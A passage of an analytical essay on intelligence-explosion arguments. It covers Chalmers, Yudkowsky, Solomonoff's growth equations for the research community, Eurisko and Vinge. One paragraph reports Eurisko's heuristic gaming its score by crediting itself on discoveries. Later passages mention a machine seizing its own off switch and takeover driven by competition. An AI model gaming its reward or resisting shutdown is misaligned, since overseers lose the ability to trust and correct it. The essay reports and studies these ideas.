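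Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is modest. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. But Turing's computer wasn't better than Turing at designing computers, so the example shows that ability has large effects, but not that those effects lead to further gains in ability. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains would approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require every gain to be at least as large as the first. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether gains of that size will continue. Chalmers accepts this. He calls the thesis the key issue, says that he has no knockdown argument for it, and regrets that none of the commentators focused on it.

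The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Suppose successive machines score 100, 110, 121 and 133 on some test of intelligence, a gain of about 10% each time. If the testers report the logarithms of these scores, the same machines get 2.00, 2.04, 2.08 and 2.12, and the percentage gains are small and shrinking. The proportionality thesis can therefore be true on one scale and false on the other. Chalmers asks for a scale that matches people's intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions come from comparing humans and animals, and may not settle which scale is right for machines far beyond both. He also suggests replacing intelligence with a more definite ability, such as programming. This makes the loop easier to test, but an explosion in programming matters to the rest of the world only if other abilities rise with it. An editor had already raised a similar doubt in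 a note in Good's 1962 essay, using the example of psychical research. Human scientists might have an advantage over machines in that field because they could draw on experiences that don't translate into machine language.

Finally, Chalmers attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to every premise. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him give the argument as a talk, complained in an article carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that this excused anything that might get in the way. The published version more carefully limits defeaters to things that stop a system from using an ability it has, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. If machines can't design much better machines, that doesn't count as a defeater, and the argument is wrong. The phrase addresses the gap between what Good's machines could do and what they will do, which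 Good had addressed only in his reply to the science fiction story. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles are motives, either people's or the machines'.

### The return on thinking

Yudkowsky treats the same unknown as a return on investment. An AI that puts intellectual work into improving itself, or into building a successor, gains some ability that it can use in the next round. Whether Good was right depends on how large that return is.

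Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because this number, k, was greater than one, the reaction sustained itself, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 with no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The example separates two quantities missing from Good's paragraph, the return on each cycle and the time a cycle takes, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium.

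He then describes three possible worlds.

- If k is below one, the explosion fizzles. Suppose that an AI's gain is only the logarithm of the work that it invests. A million units of work then return six, and adding those six to the million raises the next return to about 6.000003.
- If k is slightly above one, AI speeds up growth without any sudden break. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson. One AI would contribute little compared with the rest of the world economy, so progress would for some time depend mostly on everyone else.
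- If k is far above one, a single AI could improve very quickly by rewriting its own software or getting hold of more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky leans towards the last of these. He argues that evolution didn't take longer and longer to produce each substantial gain in the intelligence of human ancestors, and that an AI could use its discoveries to enlarge or speed up its own brain, which people have never been able to do. But he admits that his short version of the evolutionary argument is "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution is also a blind process, and the return on deliberate design could be higher or lower.

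Yudkowsky also thinks Good set the starting point much too high. Natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to write a paper on computer science, so a designer needn't surpass people at everything. He guesses that the explosion could start with an AI well short of a fast machine equivalent of von Neumann. A lower threshold makes the first machine easier to build, but it removes the guarantee in Good's definition. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than any human at designing machines, but for a lesser machine this would have to be established.

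Conitzer ran a small test of this in 2026. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single request, and when he asked for improvements it tried many, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that made it, which Conitzer attributes partly to an ordinary user's limited computing power. The companies that build the leading systems have far more. He sees less direct evidence that an AI could design and build a significantly better successor entirely by itself, though he thinks it's a real possibility. Even a few successful generations wouldn't establish the value of k. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, points out that gains over a limited number of generations don't imply that the acceleration will last. It recommends measuring the size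 of the gains along with the time and resources each generation needs.

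## How does Solomonoff's model reach infinity in a few years?

Good did not specify the size of each gain or the time it takes. Solomonoff put numbers on both, but for a community of researchers instead of a chain of machines. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls the result "arguably the first formal mathematical model" of the technological singularity. The equations take up a small part of a five-page essay. They assume that machines about as good as human scientists already exist, so Solomonoff first explains how AI might get that far.

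### Seven milestones

Solomonoff lettered the stages of AI from A to G. Only A had happened by 1985.

| Milestone | What it is | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including the kind people call creative | 1 to 50 years after 1985, much more likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
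| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a human, in the fields it was built for | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than ten years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after the equations start |

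He considered B the bottleneck. The theory would have to explain how a machine learns from data and from its own attempts, how it invents and tests new concepts, and how it stores information in a form useful for later problems. He thought too few people were working on this because the commercial success of expert systems (programs that hold many facts and rules about one field) had drawn bright graduate students into industry. He also doubted that expert systems would lead to general intelligence. They imitate conscious reasoning, and if the unconscious mind works differently, as many people suspected, adding more expert systems would have "serious limitations".

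For D, he thought it essential that the machine learn English gradually from simple sentences, as a child does. A word's meaning shifts with context, sometimes subtly, and he thought it would be too hard for people to program all the nuances well by hand. A machine that could read could learn from the world's electronic databases.

The step from E to F consists mostly of copying. Training the first machine is expensive, but its owners can copy its memory to the next one cheaply. Solomonoff put the number of creative people responsible for progress in computer science at several thousand at most, so ten thousand duplicates would more than match them. He expected the duplicates to help build more duplicates faster.

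### Eurisko, a program that worked on itself

Solomonoff could cite only unsuccessful attempts at milestone C. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had not managed to make their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, improve its own methods. Solomonoff wrote that a more recent program, Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had succeeded in several areas, but that Lenat hadn't been able to get it to devise good heuristics for itself. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as "if you have used an operation many times with success, try to generalise it".

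Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that discovered mathematical concepts by altering old ones. AM eventually stopped making discoveries because it couldn't find new heuristics for the new fields it reached. Lenat planned for Eurisko to treat heuristics as one more field to explore. This was much harder than he expected, as Lenat and Brown explain in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which Solomonoff cites.

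The difficulty was how the program stored its rules. AM kept each mathematical concept as a line or two of Lisp code, and changing a word or two often produced another sensible concept. According to Lenat (1983), the heuristics in *EURISKO* were much longer, some over a page, and altering them almost always produced rubbish. His team spent years breaking them into small labelled parts. As the average part shrank from 60 lines to three, the alterations began to produce useful rules again.

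Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships under a thick book of rules. Most entrants in the 1981 tournament brought about 20 large ships. After some 1,300 hours of computer time simulating battles, Eurisko arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons. The fleet won, and Eurisko won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat had looked over its work every twelve hours or so, removing the program's rules he thought bad and rewarding those he liked, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40%.

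Eurisko was less successful at improving itself. It found some rules about finding rules, such as never to generalise a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions. It also found that it could sometimes speed up its own code by substituting a faster test of whether two things are equal. Most of these substitutions were "downright bugs", but a few were real improvements. Its attempts to change the code that controlled the whole program always caused bugs.

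One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible score, and Lenat couldn't at first see why it was so good. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The rules could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat put a small part of the code where they couldn't reach it.

Solomonoff's summary is therefore a little harsh, since Lenat did report a few good heuristics that the program had devised. In about 500 hours on mathematics, for example, it produced eleven that he considered valuable, though none was a powerful new rule for set theory or number theory. But a person still did much of the selecting, and the program couldn't improve its own central machinery at all, so it was well short of the point where Solomonoff's equations begin.

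### Two equations

The model has four quantities. Time, t, is in years. The research community, c, is the combined capacity of human and machine computer scientists, and it starts at 1. Computing power per dollar, x, also starts at 1. The spending rate, R, measures how much money goes into AI computers every year, on a scale where 1 would buy the equal of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. The first equation is

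dc/dt = Rx

The community grows each year by the amount of computing the money buys. If R is 0.1 and computing has become three times cheaper, the community gains 0.3 of a human community that year. Solomonoff assumes that machines start work as soon as they are paid for and never wear out. In the model, only hardware costs money, which fits his point that a trained machine costs almost nothing to copy. Sandberg notes that the number of humans stays constant, so all the growth comes from machines.

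The second equation is

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

ln is the natural logarithm, and the rate of change of ln x is the percentage growth rate of x. So the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff based the constant A on experience with humans alone (c = 1), when computing power per dollar doubled about every four years. A doubling adds ln 2, or 0.693, to ln x, so A is 0.693 divided by 4, which is 0.1733 per year.

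In Solomonoff's model, each doubling of computing power per dollar takes four years of work by a community the size of the human one. Two such communities need two years, and a hundred need about two weeks. The model therefore assumes that twice as many researchers make exactly twice the progress, and that the thirtieth doubling is no harder than the first. It also assumes that cheaper computing comes entirely from the research community's work and doesn't depend on other limits, such as how quickly chip factories can be built.

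To combine the equations, compare how fast x and c rise. By the second equation, x rises at the rate Acx. By the first, c rises at the rate Rx. Dividing one by the other cancels x:

dx/dc = Ac/R

Each small addition to the community therefore raises computing power per dollar by an amount proportional to the community's size. Adding up these increases from the starting point, where both quantities are 1, gives

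x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1)

Putting this into the first equation gives one with c alone:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

### Why every budget leads to infinity

At the start, c² − 1 is zero, so the community grows at the rate R. Any positive R pushes c above 1, which makes the first term positive too, and that term increases with the square of c. Once the community is large, R and the −1 hardly matter, and the equation is approximately dc/dt = (A/2)c². This is the hyperbolic equation dN/dt = N²/C, with C equal to 2/A, or about 11.5 years. The time left before the infinity point is then about 11.5 years divided by c, whatever the budget. c stays at 1 only if nothing is spent, and computing power per dollar then doubles every four years forever.

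Solomonoff gave the time to the infinity point for three spending rates. The equation also has an exact solution, which gives slightly shorter times.

| R | Solomonoff's time (years) | Exact time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 1.59 |
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |
| 0.001 | | 33.9 |
| 0.0001 | | 47.1 |

For the exact solution, let k stand for 2R/A − 1. If k is positive, then

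c = √k · tan(A√k·t/2 + arctan(1/√k))

The tangent of an angle becomes infinite when the angle reaches 90 degrees, and here that happens at the time

T = (2/(A√k)) · arctan √k

When R is below about 0.087, k is negative. With m standing for √(1 − 2R/A), the time is then

T = (1/(Am)) · ln((1 + m)/(1 − m))

The two columns of times differ by only about a tenth of a year, which doesn't affect Solomonoff's argument. He may have calculated his figures by solving the equation in small steps on a computer. That method always lags a little behind a curve that bends upwards, and steps of about a hundredth of a year would leave gaps of roughly this size.

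The size of the budget has surprisingly little effect on when the infinity point arrives. With ten thousand computer scientists in the human community, R = 0.0001 pays for a single brain-sized machine in the first year, and the community still becomes infinite within half a century. For most of that time, humans do the work, making computing ten times cheaper every 13.3 years without any help. A tenth of the budget therefore buys the same machines 13.3 years later, so cutting the budget tenfold never delays the infinity point by more than 13.3 years. This result assumes that people can keep up the four-year doubling by themselves for decades.

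### Eleven years, step by step

Solomonoff used the middle case, R = 0.1, for his forecast. At starting prices, buying the equal of the human community on this budget would take ten years.

| Year | Research community (c) | Computing power per dollar (x) | Time for x to double at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 8.7 | 5 | 22 | 10 months |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5 months |
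| 10.4 | 20 | 347 | 10 weeks |
| 10.8 | 50 | 2,170 | 4 weeks |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,660 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | no value | no value | |

The community grows by 11% in the first year, only slightly more than the 10% that the same money would buy if prices stayed constant. It takes almost half the time to the infinity point to double for the first time. It reaches ten times its original size a little over a year before the infinity point, and a hundred times about six weeks before.

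Spending through year 10.9 adds up to only 1.09 on Solomonoff's scale, which at starting prices would buy slightly more than one extra human community. If computing never got cheaper, this budget would therefore bring the community to 2.1 by that year. If prices halved every four years regardless of what the machines did, it would reach 4.2. The rest of the growth to 100 comes from machines making machines cheaper.

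### From the equations to a calendar

Solomonoff's equations give times from a starting point, which he had to date. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about ten million dollars in 1985, which puts ten thousand such machines at 100 billion dollars. If the price halves every four years, it falls a thousandfold in about forty years, so around 2025 the same machines would cost 100 million dollars, or ten thousand dollars each. He started the equations at that date. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on is a tenth of the price of all ten thousand machines, so R = 0.1, and the infinity point comes about 11 years later, around 2036.

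The paper isn't quite consistent about what has happened by t=0. Sandberg takes this starting point to be the arrival of near-human machine intelligence (milestone E), when the community is still almost entirely human. On that reading c = 1 is right, and the machines match the humans (milestone F) after 5.3 years. But Solomonoff also wrote that the 100 million dollars "would put us at t=0", which sounds as if somebody has already bought the ten thousand machines. The community would then start at 2, as he implied when he said that computing costs would halve every two years once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones. Starting at 2 brings the infinity point forward from 11 years to about 8.4.

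A difference of two and a half years is small compared with the uncertainty in the milestones. If B came in 1987, at the early end of Solomonoff's more likely range, and "a few years" means three, adding up his shortest estimates puts G in 2016. If B came in 2010 and the later steps took as long as he thought they might, G would come in 2044. The hardware calculation gives a date inside that range, but it only estimates when the machines would be affordable. Making them intelligent would also require a theory, and Solomonoff had no equation for when someone would discover it.

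Solomonoff later thought that everything was moving faster. His *Abstracts of Selected Publications* gives the time for computing costs to halve as about 18 months and says he would be "much surprised" if the singularity took as much as 20 years. If the halving time is 18 months instead of four years and R is still 0.1, the equations reach infinity in 5.6 years instead of 11.

### Where the equations might fail

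Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity and relied only on a hundredfold growth of the community. The part of the model he trusted least was the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing. That fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming to last for "several more orders of magnitude" (factors of ten), but for any after those, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

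Expecting the community to grow a hundredfold takes a good deal of that faith. By the time c reaches 100, computing power per dollar has increased by a factor of 8,660 since the start of the equations, on top of a thousandfold increase between 1985 and the start. The total increase is nearly seven orders of magnitude. More than six of the doublings in computing power per dollar must happen in the last year or so, each within weeks or months.

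The forecast would change little if computing power per dollar stopped improving once it reached a thousand times its starting value. By then the community would be about 34 times its original size, and the same budget would be buying the equivalent of a hundred human communities a year. The community would reach 100 times its original size after 11.3 years instead of 10.9. If the improvement stopped at a factor of 100, however, that would take nearly 19 years.

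Solomonoff added two afterthoughts to the paper, which partly cancel each other. He suspected that he had underestimated the cost of brain-sized hardware by a factor of 3 to 10. At the human pace of progress, the equations would then start to apply 6 to 13 years later. But he also thought he had overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the computer science community, by at least the same factor and "probably much more".

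Solomonoff reasoned that one large mind should be far more productive than many small ones. He summed this up in the motto that it is better for two experts to share a head than a room. Two scientists working separately produce about twice as much as one, and two who communicate very well produce far more. But people communicate mostly in words, through a very narrow channel, and have little access to each other's wordless concepts. The parts of a large machine could share everything in full detail.

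If Solomonoff was right, his equations understate the growth, because they assume that a community ten times as large is only ten times as productive. But he offered no measurements to support the idea. It also applies more clearly to a single large machine than to the ten thousand duplicates he described earlier. The duplicates would all start with the same memory and training, so they might well have the same ideas.

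### A century of inventions in a year

In the paper, subtitled *Reflections on social effects*, Solomonoff asked how a scientific community a hundred times as large would affect everyone else. He listed what the previous hundred years had produced, including relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, space rockets, nuclear power, the hydrogen bomb, lasers and computers. Any one of these might take a person years to understand. He asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year.

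The comparison is looser than the model because c in the equations measures computer scientists, while the inventions on Solomonoff's list came from all of science and engineering. He counted at most several thousand computer scientists. A hundredfold increase from ten thousand gives the equivalent of a million researchers, not a hundred times all the scientists in the world. Sandberg similarly describes the model as one of a particular technological community, not of technological growth in general, though he finds it plausible that such a rapid rise in computing power would affect society profoundly.

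Solomonoff had long worried about this. As a student in Chicago he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, but Grace Solomonoff records that nobody responded. In 1985 he gave nuclear energy as an example of a badly handled technology. He thought that after decades of working out how to use it, people had gained little of value from it, either in weapons or in power stations.

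Solomonoff thought intelligent machines could help people cope with the flood of inventions. The machines could explain each new technology in terms people understand, since a general theory of problem solving would probably also reveal a great deal about the human mind. If the machines could not explain a technology, people would be "foolish indeed" to use it. The machines could also predict the results of social action, because by milestone G they would have far better models of society than anyone had in 1985 and far more computing power to run them.

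Even with better models, a public prediction can change what people do and so make itself false. Sometimes no prediction that could be published would come true, and sometimes any of several would, because people had heard it. Solomonoff imagined a case where the machine could predict either that many people would be hurt or that nobody would, and whichever prediction it announced would come true. Since both predictions would be accurate, he suggested giving the machine "ethical guidelines" or having a person decide what to publish. He also warned that people might bias the answers by feeding the machine selected data or asking a badly framed question. His discussion doesn't cover the possibility that the machine might have aims of its own, which had worried Good since 1959.

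## Is Solomonoff's infinity point a version of Good's explosion?

Solomonoff's 1985 essay doesn't mention Good. Its reference list has four items: Lenat and Brown's article on Eurisko, a study that used computers to simulate scientific discovery, a forthcoming book by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, and Solomonoff's own report on training machines. All four are about how to build an intelligent machine. He cites nobody on what would happen after someone built one, so the lack of a reference to Good is only weak evidence that he hadn't read him.

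### Did Solomonoff borrow the idea?

Grace Solomonoff's 2026 biography names dozens of people her husband knew, studied under or read, but not Good. The two men might have met in January 1963, when Good gave one of the talks on which he based his 1965 paper at a meeting of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Solomonoff had published in the convention record of one of that institute's predecessors in 1957. But there is no evidence that he attended the talk or took anything from Good.

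Solomonoff could also have come across the idea elsewhere. Minsky, a close friend from 1952 onwards, wrote in 1966 that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs could genuinely improve themselves. Solomonoff himself had presented a paper at Dartmouth in 1956, three years before Good's perceptron report, on how machines could improve themselves by learning from examples. His 1985 essay begins its discussion of machines that work on their own improvement with Newell and Simon.

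Good and Solomonoff both built their careers on probability. Solomonoff's algorithmic probability measures how plausible each hypothesis is before any evidence comes in, which a Bayesian like Good needs to know. Both men also studied networks of artificial neurons early on, and Solomonoff's first publications, between 1950 and 1953, were three papers on them. Their approaches then diverged. Good expected engineers to build the first ultraintelligent machine largely out of artificial neurons, while Solomonoff turned to programs that find patterns in symbols. Minsky later recalled completely replacing his own neural-network approach with Solomonoff's early ideas about finding such patterns.

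Science fiction is another possible common source. Good remarks that people seldom made his point about the last invention outside science fiction, and that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously, in a passage reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Solomonoff was president of the science fiction club at the University of Chicago. Chalmers names John Campbell's 1932 story *The Last Evolution* as a forerunner of Good's chain of machines. Campbell later edited *Astounding*, one of the two magazines Grace Solomonoff mentions in describing her husband's tastes.

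Solomonoff was worried about the dangers before Good had published anything about an explosion. In his third year at Chicago, he called for a conference on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics but got no response. *Events Foreseen* (Solomonoff, 2020), an earlier biography by his widow, mentions an unsuccessful attempt around 1950 to bring together scientists interested in thinking machines, which may be the same episode. Good didn't propose his own association until 1970.

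### Better machines and more machines

Each machine in Good's explosion is better than the last, whereas the machines in Solomonoff's equations can all be equally good. Their number grows every year because computing gets cheaper.

| | Good (1965) | Solomonoff (1985) |
|---|---|---|
| What rises | The quality of the best machine | The combined capacity of all researchers, human and machine |
| Why it rises | Each machine designs a better one | Research makes computing cheaper, so the same budget buys more machines |
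| What has to exist first | A machine that far surpasses every human | A machine about as good as a human scientist, which its owners can copy |
| Rate | None | Computing power per dollar doubles with every four years of work by a community of human size |
| Budget | A price for the first machine, none for its successors | Ten million dollars a year in the main example |
| Result | Human intelligence is far behind | Infinity after about 11 years, though Solomonoff relied only on hundredfold growth |
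| Main worry | The machine may not be docile | Inventions may arrive faster than society can absorb them |

By the time the community has grown a hundredfold, nearly all its members could be copies of the first machine that matched a human, and none would need to be smarter than a good computer scientist. Good's argument can't start from such a machine, because he assumes that the machine is a better designer than the people who made it and infers from this that it can improve on its own design.

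Good's explosion could happen even if the price of computing stayed the same. A single machine might write a better program for the computer it already runs on, and that program might write a better one still. Solomonoff's equations have no term for this, and they give only linear growth when the price of computing is fixed.

One could extend the equations to include better programs. If a new program does the same work on half the hardware, each dollar buys twice as many machine scientists, as if the price of chips had halved. The growth would then come partly from machines redesigning their own software, which seems much closer to Good's explosion. But the new program would be no more intelligent than the old one, and Good's explosion requires an increase in intelligence.

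The two loops share an important premise. Good points out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so machines can do it. Solomonoff assumes the same thing in his second equation, which counts machine scientists equally with human ones in the work of making computing cheaper.

Solomonoff's version also avoids the gap that Good left when he compared his machine with a single person. Solomonoff compares the machines with the whole community of computer scientists, and he gets enough machines by copying them.

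### When more becomes better

Solomonoff's prose is closer to Good than his equations are. He wrote that several of the most important things such machines could do "depend on their being much more intelligent than humans", then asked how long milestones F and G would take. He describes each milestone as a single machine with at least the capacity of a whole community. The equations include only total capacity, so one enormous mind is equivalent to ten thousand ordinary ones with the same total.

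The difference matters because of his afterthought that two experts work better in one head than in one room. If a machine with ten times the capacity does far more than ten times the work, then buying hardware produces better researchers as well as more of them. If doubling the community's capacity made research four times as fast instead of twice as fast, then with R = 0.1 the infinity point would come after about 6.9 years instead of 11.

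Good made a similar assumption in 1965. He guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would cost twice as much as an ordinary machine mind, which implies that a modest increase in size brings a large increase in ability. Neither man had measurements showing that ability grows faster than size. But Good expected his machine to go on to improve the design, while the machine in Solomonoff's afterthought is better simply because it is bigger.

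Chalmers shows how the two processes could work together. He treats Solomonoff's idea as a "speed explosion", in which faster processors make faster designers, who need less time to produce the next processor. He mentions the growing population of machine researchers only in a footnote, though the ten thousand duplicates in Solomonoff's essay suggest that Solomonoff was thinking at least as much about the number of researchers as about their speed. In Chalmers's example, a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first successor takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years.

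After ten generations in this example, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as the first machine but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Suppose that speed then reaches a physical limit, so that each further generation takes about 17 hours. If each generation is still 10% more intelligent than the last, the machines pass a hundred times the original intelligence four weeks later. The speed explosion could therefore end early and still leave the machines fast enough to make Good's explosion very quick.

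### Vinge's black hole

Vernor Vinge had already given the subject its best-known name when Solomonoff's essay came out. He said in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, by Vinge, lists a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first treatment of it in print. Sandberg credits a later essay with coining the term, which dates the coinage ten years too late.

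Vinge predicts in the column that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history will then have reached a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He uses the comparison only to say that nobody can see in, although physicists' equations also give infinite values at a black hole's centre. He gives no growth equation, and his evidence comes from science fiction, whose writers, he says, can no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. In his view, a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible.

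He built a novel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), around the same difficulty. Its characters have jumped forward in time inside sealed fields and come out to find that the rest of humanity had vanished in the twenty-third century. Those who left latest have much better machines than those who left earlier, so the survivors can tell that technology was advancing very quickly. But none of them saw the end, and they argue about whether humanity was destroyed or became something greater. The novel leaves the question open.

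Vinge first discussed Good's argument at length in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He quotes the paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine and says that Good "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argues that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This criticism is fair to the paragraph he quotes, but not to Good's work as a whole. Good had mentioned extermination in 1959, and his 1970 story of a machine that gradually takes over its own off switch is about this loss of control.

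Vinge was also more pessimistic than Good had been in 1965 about keeping the machine docile. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous unrestricted machines. Five years after Vinge, Good wrote that competition between countries made a takeover by machines unavoidable.

Vinge adds to Good's account the claim that more intelligent beings would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Shrinking intervals add up to a finite time if each is half the last, but not if the steps take a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on. In that case the total time grows without limit, and nothing becomes infinite at any date. Vinge doesn't say how quickly the intervals shrink. He calls the process "an exponential runaway", but literal exponential growth wouldn't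 reach infinity at any date.

Vinge's reference list includes Good but not Solomonoff, although Vinge and Solomonoff both treated hardware progress as dependent on the amount of intelligence working on it. Vinge expected that if nobody created superhuman intelligence, hardware improvements would begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people wouldn't be able to automate the design work that further progress required. But Solomonoff assumed that people by themselves could keep halving the price of hardware every four years.

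### Would Vinge have counted Solomonoff's forecast?

Vinge considers the creation of something more intelligent than humans to be the essence of the singularity. Without it, he writes, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This describes Solomonoff's century of inventions in a single year well. If copies of human-level scientists produced those inventions, Solomonoff's model would give an enormous glut but no singularity in Vinge's sense.

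Vinge's distinction between "weakly" and "strongly" superhuman minds bears on the same point. A weakly superhuman mind thinks like a human but much faster, while a strongly superhuman one would be better in some deeper way that he finds hard to describe. He asks whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Solomonoff's equations need only weakly superhuman minds, or just a large number of ordinary ones, whereas Good's definition seems to require the strong kind.

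The dog example hurts Solomonoff's case less than it seems to, because dogs don't write down what they discover for other dogs to build on. Human scientists do, and they went from Newton's physics to quantum mechanics in under 250 years with no known increase in individual intelligence. A vast number of human-level researchers could therefore make great discoveries. Nobody knows whether they could also discover how to make a strongly superhuman mind, but if they could, Solomonoff's growth would lead to Vinge's singularity even though it didn't start as one.

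The two men also disagreed about how predictable the future would be. Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". Solomonoff thought that milestone G would make the future easier to foresee, because the machines could predict the results of social action and explain new technologies to people. These claims are compatible if only the machines can predict the future. But Solomonoff's optimism depends on the machines being able to explain their predictions to people, and a strongly superhuman mind might be no more able to explain its plans to people than people are to explain theirs to dogs.

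### How later writers joined the three

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) lists Good, Solomonoff and Vinge among the mathematicians who had "engaged in singularity thoughts", but his definitions separate Good's idea from Solomonoff's. He uses "explosion" for a rapid increase and "singularity" for an infinite change in a finite time. He also distinguishes intelligence from speed, by which he means the growth of computing resources, because if everything inside a simulated world ran faster by the same factor, its inhabitants might not notice any change. In these terms, Good predicted an intelligence explosion and Solomonoff's equations describe a speed singularity.

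Hutter regards "Solomonoff's law" as the most compelling argument for a singularity. He states it in words that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, a passage Chalmers also quotes. Computing speed doubles every two years of work, so once machines do the work, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. This version is simpler than Solomonoff's model because it leaves out money. In Yudkowsky's version, all the machines speed up at no cost whenever the research succeeds, whereas in Solomonoff's model the machines already bought never speed up, and new ones cost money.

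The difference has a large effect on the date. A community of machines equal to the human one, with Solomonoff's four-year doubling time and free, continuous upgrades, reaches infinity in 5.8 years, about half the time his model gives with R = 0.1. Many readers probably know Solomonoff's argument only through Yudkowsky's summary in a 1996 article. Chalmers notes that the article is now marked "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky's later work doesn't endorse the argument from hardware trends.

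Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, treats Good and Solomonoff as defenders of a single hypothesis, that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement. He takes the mechanism from Good and cites Solomonoff and Nick Bostrom for hyperbolic growth. However, Solomonoff's model describes hyperbolic growth in the research community's total capacity, not in the intelligence of any machine. Thorstad also sets aside economic claims about rapid growth, which he considers weaker and worth taking seriously. Solomonoff's model arguably has more in common with those claims, since it includes a budget and a falling price of computing.

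Sandberg's list of senses separates the three writers, but his treatment of Vinge suggests that the letters he assigns depend partly on whether someone has turned the argument into equations. He calls Vinge's account of the runaway a restatement of Good's model. The roboticist Hans Moravec based equations on Vinge's account, and Sandberg gives these the same three letters as Solomonoff's, including the one for infinite progress.

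*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) traces the idea through Good, Vinge and Kurzweil and objects that a technological singularity isn't a mathematical one. The objection is right about all three, but Solomonoff's infinity point is a mathematical singularity by construction. More recently, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* has joined the two traditions again by taking its title from Good's term and citing Solomonoff's essay.

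### One idea or two?

Treating the explosion and the infinity point as one idea has some justification. In both, machines take over the research that produces machines, and each advance speeds up the next. In his afterthought, Solomonoff also converts extra capacity into extra quality, much as Good does in his double-cost premise. Anyone who thinks that size alone makes a mind cleverer may see little reason to separate the two ideas.

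But Chalmers is right that they are logically independent, since either could happen without the other. The same discovery could also ruin one and leave the other unharmed:

| Suppose that ... | Good's explosion | Solomonoff's infinity point |
|---|---|---|
| Computing stops getting cheaper | Could still happen through better programs | Doesn't happen; growth becomes linear |
| No machine can be much cleverer than the cleverest human | Can't happen | Could still happen with human-level machines |
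| Each machine needs its own expensive training | Could still happen, one machine at a time | Comes later, because each machine costs more |
| Extra researchers add nothing to the speed of research | Could still happen if cleverer ones do | Doesn't happen |

The infinity point is therefore better understood as a second way for machine research to speed itself up than as a quantified version of Good's argument. Solomonoff estimated how fast the price of computing falls, but his equations leave out the unknown in Good's argument, which is how much better a machine each machine can design. A rapid fall in the price of computing would support Solomonoff's forecast but provide little evidence for or against Good's. A test of Good's forecast would have to show whether a machine can design a more capable successor with the same amount of hardware, and whether that successor can do it again.

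## When does a self-improvement loop run away?

If a machine can design a more capable successor, and every successor can do the same, ability might become infinite at a definite date, grow at a steady percentage rate, or level off. The outcome depends on how much ability each generation gains and how long each generation takes.

### Generations as a series

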